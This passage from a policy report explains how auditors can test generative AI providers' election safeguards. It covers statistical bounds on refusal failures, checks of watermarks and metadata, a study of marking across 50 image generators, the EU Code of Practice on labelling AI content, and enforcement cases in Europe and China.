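$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 1\%$$

The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the system fails on less than about 1% of such requests. When there are no failures, dividing three by the number of trials gives approximately this upper limit.

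| Independent trials | Failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

The same method shows how uncertain OpenAI's own figures are. For its main image model, one failure in about 282 independent political prompts would be consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 1.7%.

The bound holds only for that prompt set and that version of the system. It doesn't cover a prompt in Polish if the audit used only English and Spanish. It is also little help in predicting whether a determined user will succeed, because such a user will keep trying until some wording works.

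Independence is a demanding assumption too. An auditor could reach 300 trials by sending 30 prompts ten times each, but a system that refuses a prompt once will probably refuse it again. If ρ is the correlation between repeats of the same prompt and *m* is the number of repeats, the 300 trials are worth roughly this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{300}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With ten repeats and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to about 55 trials, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 5%. An auditor who sees no failures can't estimate the correlation from the results. Writing many different prompts is therefore safer than repeating a few, although some repetition is needed to find out how consistent the system is.

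Comparing the parties takes many trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between refusal rates of 10% and 20%, an auditor needs about 200 independent requests for each party. Detecting a difference between 10% and 12% takes about 3,800 for each party.

Matched pairs help because the auditor can ignore pairs in which both requests got the same answer. Suppose that, out of 200 pairs, the system refuses only the Republican's request in 15 and only the Democrat's in five. If it treated the parties alike, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. That is some evidence of bias. But an auditor who makes 20 such comparisons, across different offices, languages and media, should expect about one split that uneven even if the system is fair, so the main comparison should be in the published plan.

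### Checking the marks

To check a provider's marks, the auditor has to save the file exactly as the system delivers it, before any platform can strip the metadata. The auditor then uses separate tools to read the metadata and verify any C2PA signature, and the provider's own detector to check for its watermark. Repeating these checks after cropping, compressing and screenshotting the file shows whether ordinary editing could explain a missing mark in a published ad.

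A watermark detector usually finds only the mark it was built for, so a file that tests negative may still come from another company's tool. Detectors can also report a mark that isn't there, so an auditor needs genuine photographs and other companies' AI images as controls. By the same arithmetic as for refusals, the auditor would have to test about 3,000 unmarked files and get no false alarms to show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 0.1%. A high standard is sensible because false alarms on genuine footage would make it easier to dismiss real events as fake (the liar's dividend).

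A yes-or-no result doesn't show how certain a detection is. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, propose three possible results for text watermarks: "watermark supported", "not supported" and "inconclusive". Their method sets separate limits for wrongly attributing a text to a system and for wrongly ruling the system out. A detector for political images could use the same scheme. A newspaper might want a very low risk of wrongly accusing a campaign, while a researcher screening thousands of ads might care more about missing some.

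Most watermark detectors belong to the companies that add the marks, so an auditor who relies on them is trusting the company being audited. One solution is a blind test, in which the auditor submits a mix of marked and unmarked files without telling the provider which is which, then compares the answers with a private list of the marked files. This can expose a poor detector, but it can't find a mark for which the provider offers no detector.

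Gemini's check of Greg Abbott's picture of James Talarico shows what a detector can establish. Tuquero quotes the result as "most or all of this image was edited or generated with Google AI." This is good evidence that a signal from Google's tools was present and readable after the picture went online.

This result leaves most questions about compliance open. "Edited or generated" could mean that someone used Google's model to create the whole picture or to alter an existing one. The result doesn't show who used the tool, what they asked for or whether Google's system warned them. A single picture also can't show how often the marks work, since reporters are less likely to write about an image in which a detector found nothing.

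### Marks on 50 image generators

Rijsbosch and colleagues carried out the broadest published check of this kind. They chose 50 widely used image generators from search results, Apple's App Store and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They made at least two images with each, using the neutral prompt "A PhD student" and a request for a deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. If a generator blocked the Trump request, they asked for a fake flood in Maastricht instead.

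They then read each system's documentation, inspected its code where they could, and ran the saved pictures through one program that combined several detectors.

| Finding | Systems out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Any machine-readable mark | 19 (38%) |
| Metadata that indicated AI origin | 12 |
| Invisible watermark | 8 |
| Visible label that users couldn't remove | 4 (8%) |
| Visible label, including removable ones | 9 (18%) |

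One system used both metadata and a watermark, so the two rows add up to 20 rather than 19. Of the ten companies that ran their own models, eight used a machine-readable mark but only two added a visible label. None of the nine systems with visible labels reserved them for deepfakes, and each put the same label on the PhD student as on Trump.

Five of the 19 systems with a mark put it on only some of their pictures. A test with one picture per system could easily have passed or failed those five by chance, which is a strong reason to repeat trials.

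The results cover the period before the EU's marking duty began, so they don't show how many companies broke the law. They may also miss some marks. A company could have used a secret watermark, and some apps had no download button, so saving the picture another way may have removed its metadata. The results may also include marks that didn't exist, because the scoring rules accepted a provider's written statement as evidence. A compliance audit should count only marks that can be found in the file.

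Nobody seems to have repeated the study on the same scale. In the September 2026 upload test described earlier, which shares an author with the study, 15 of 17 files from ten tools had a detectable mark. That higher share is not directly comparable with the study's 38%, because the later test counted files instead of systems and covered far fewer tools.

Documentation can mislead a reviewer about whether a system marks its output. In six of the eight systems with an invisible watermark, the provider hadn't disclosed it. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that wrote 3,500 marketing items a day. Its documentation correctly described it as generative, but its text had no machine-readable mark. Manual and automated audits both found the missing mark, while a review of the documents alone flagged nothing.

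### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes how providers can show that they meet the marking duty in Article 50. Independent experts drafted it, and signing is voluntary. Providers that sign commit to marking their output, providing a way to detect the marks, meeting quality requirements for marking and detection, and testing and documenting their compliance.

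Under the first commitment, signatories must use both metadata and a watermark on pictures, audio and video, and must prohibit users from deliberately removing the metadata. A campaign that strips it from the confession video would therefore break the provider's terms. A button that adds a visible label is only a recommendation.

The commitment on detection would help an outside auditor a great deal. Signatories must provide a detector for every kind of mark they use, and journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers get free access with no limit on requests. Users can request a signed, downloadable result that includes the time and a hash of the file, which would be useful evidence in a dispute over an ad. Where feasible, the detector must also indicate whether it found metadata or a watermark.

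A provider that replaces its detector must make sure the new one can still recognise older files. If it closes down without a replacement, it must give the detector to the authorities. This matters for election media because a clip can circulate long after the product that made it is discontinued, as Sora's videos may.

The quality requirements cover effectiveness, reliability, robustness and interoperability. Providers must test their marks against changes such as compression, cropping, screenshots and filming a screen, as well as deliberate attempts to remove or copy a mark. They must demonstrate "low error rates", but the Code sets no maximum, so two companies could both report success while using quite different standards.

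The Code's interoperability requirement may eventually spare journalists from trying one detector after another. By 2 February 2027, signatories must adopt at least one way of connecting their watermark detectors. They could use a common access method, put a public signal in the file that identifies the right detector, build a shared detector, or choose another solution that works comparably well.

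Under the fourth commitment, providers test their systems before release and regularly afterwards. Until recognised benchmarks exist, they use their own tests and industry practice, and can choose to bring in independent experts. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), which concerns text, criticises Article 50 itself for requiring neither a shared test nor an independent auditor. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) offers an open benchmark for images, audio and video, but providers don't have to use it.

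About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission. By 18 November the total was 266, of which 103 had signed the section for providers. Those 103 include Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as the airline Lufthansa and Barcelona's provincial council. xAI, Midjourney, Adobe and ElevenLabs, which all make tools that a campaign might use for the four requests, are not on the provider list. The number of signatures is therefore a poor guide to how much political media the Code covers.

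Companies that haven't signed the Code of Practice must still obey Article 50. The European Commission says that they must show their own methods are adequate, and that national market surveillance authorities will assess them individually. Signatories have an easier route, because regulators will focus on whether they follow the Code. Signatories must provide their compliance documents and access to their marking and detection tools when these authorities make a reasoned request. Signing doesn't conclusively prove compliance, and Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, expects much to depend on how the authorities interpret the rules in practice.

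Even strict enforcement of the Code wouldn't check whether a system refuses to make fake confessions, reminds users about state law or treats political parties alike, because the Code's provider section doesn't cover those promises. Checking them still requires an audit with test prompts.

### Logs, outside auditors and advertisement libraries

A provider's own records could settle some cases that the published ad alone can't. Suppose the provider keeps a fingerprint of each file it generates, a compact description that software can match even after someone has edited the file. If a broadcaster submits the confession video and finds a match, the provider can check whether it put a mark on the original that was later lost.

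The Code treats fingerprints and logs as optional extras. It limits both to the system's output, requires secure storage and deletion, and gives users some control over what the provider keeps. It creates no general duty to store prompts. A log that follows these rules could confirm that a system made the video but couldn't show whether the user had mentioned an election.

A provider could answer that question by storing prompts, but this would seriously reduce users' privacy. A campaign's prompts could reveal its strategy or an attack it decided not to run, and a journalist's could identify a source. The provider could instead store a few coded facts with each fingerprint, such as "marked", "reminder shown" and "user said election ad", and delete them a few months after the vote. This would still reveal something about users' politics, and outsiders would have to trust that the provider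 coded the facts correctly.

An outside auditor with access to real requests could check the coding. Real requests would also show how the system treats ordinary users, who may write very differently from someone designing a test. But relevant requests are rare. If 500 in a million lead to an item that must carry a disclosure, as in the earlier example, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about five. To find 300, the auditor would have to read about 600,000 requests, nearly all from people with no connection to politics.

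The auditor could reduce this intrusion by reading mostly requests that the provider's classifier flagged as political, plus a small random sample of the rest to estimate what the classifier missed. The provider should remove names and account details first. An auditor whose contract requires the provider's permission to publish may not be able to report a bad result.

Ad libraries raise fewer privacy concerns because the ads are already public. They show who paid for an ad and roughly how many people saw it, but not which model made it. Tuquero found in Meta's library that AI ads about Talarico from the group Citizens for Sanity had about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook. Researchers could run providers' detectors over a whole library and compare the results with the ads' visible disclosures.

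| Result for a published ad | Provider | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Mark found, disclosure visible | Its mark worked | Disclosed the use of AI |
| Mark found, no disclosure | Its mark worked | Did not disclose, which may or may not be illegal |
| No mark found, disclosure visible | Unclear | Disclosed the use of AI |
| No mark found, no disclosure | Unclear | Unclear, because the ad may contain no AI |

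The comparison is therefore better at finding sponsors who don't disclose than providers who don't mark their files. Adding the providers' fingerprints would resolve some of the unclear cases. To protect customers, a provider could confirm only that its system made an ad and whether it marked the file, and require a court order before naming the account.

### Enforcement in Europe and China

European regulators have had little time to enforce Article 50, which has applied only since August. National preparations were also late. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that by March only eight member states had told the Commission about their single contact points for market surveillance, although the deadline was August 2025.

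In April 2026, China's internet regulator found that three ByteDance products had not properly labelled AI-generated content: the video editor Jianying (the Chinese version of CapCut), the character app Maoxiang and the media generator Jimeng. The regulator found the failures through inspections, according to *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026). Reuters reported that the authorities summoned those responsible, ordered them to fix the problems, and warned and penalised them, but gave no details of the penalties.

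A wider campaign against AI misuse had removed more than 5.6 million pieces of content and dealt with over 2,400 websites and apps by September, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). Those totals mostly concern what people posted, including false information and impersonation, so they don't measure how many providers failed to mark their output.

A smaller case that month shows more clearly what inspectors look for. *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) describes a company in Sichuan that offered AI chat and image generation inside the messaging app WeChat. Its content had no visible labels and no hidden labels in the metadata, and files that users exported had no visible labels either. The regulator ordered the service offline. The company had also skipped a required security assessment, so the missing labels may not have been the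 only reason for such a severe penalty.
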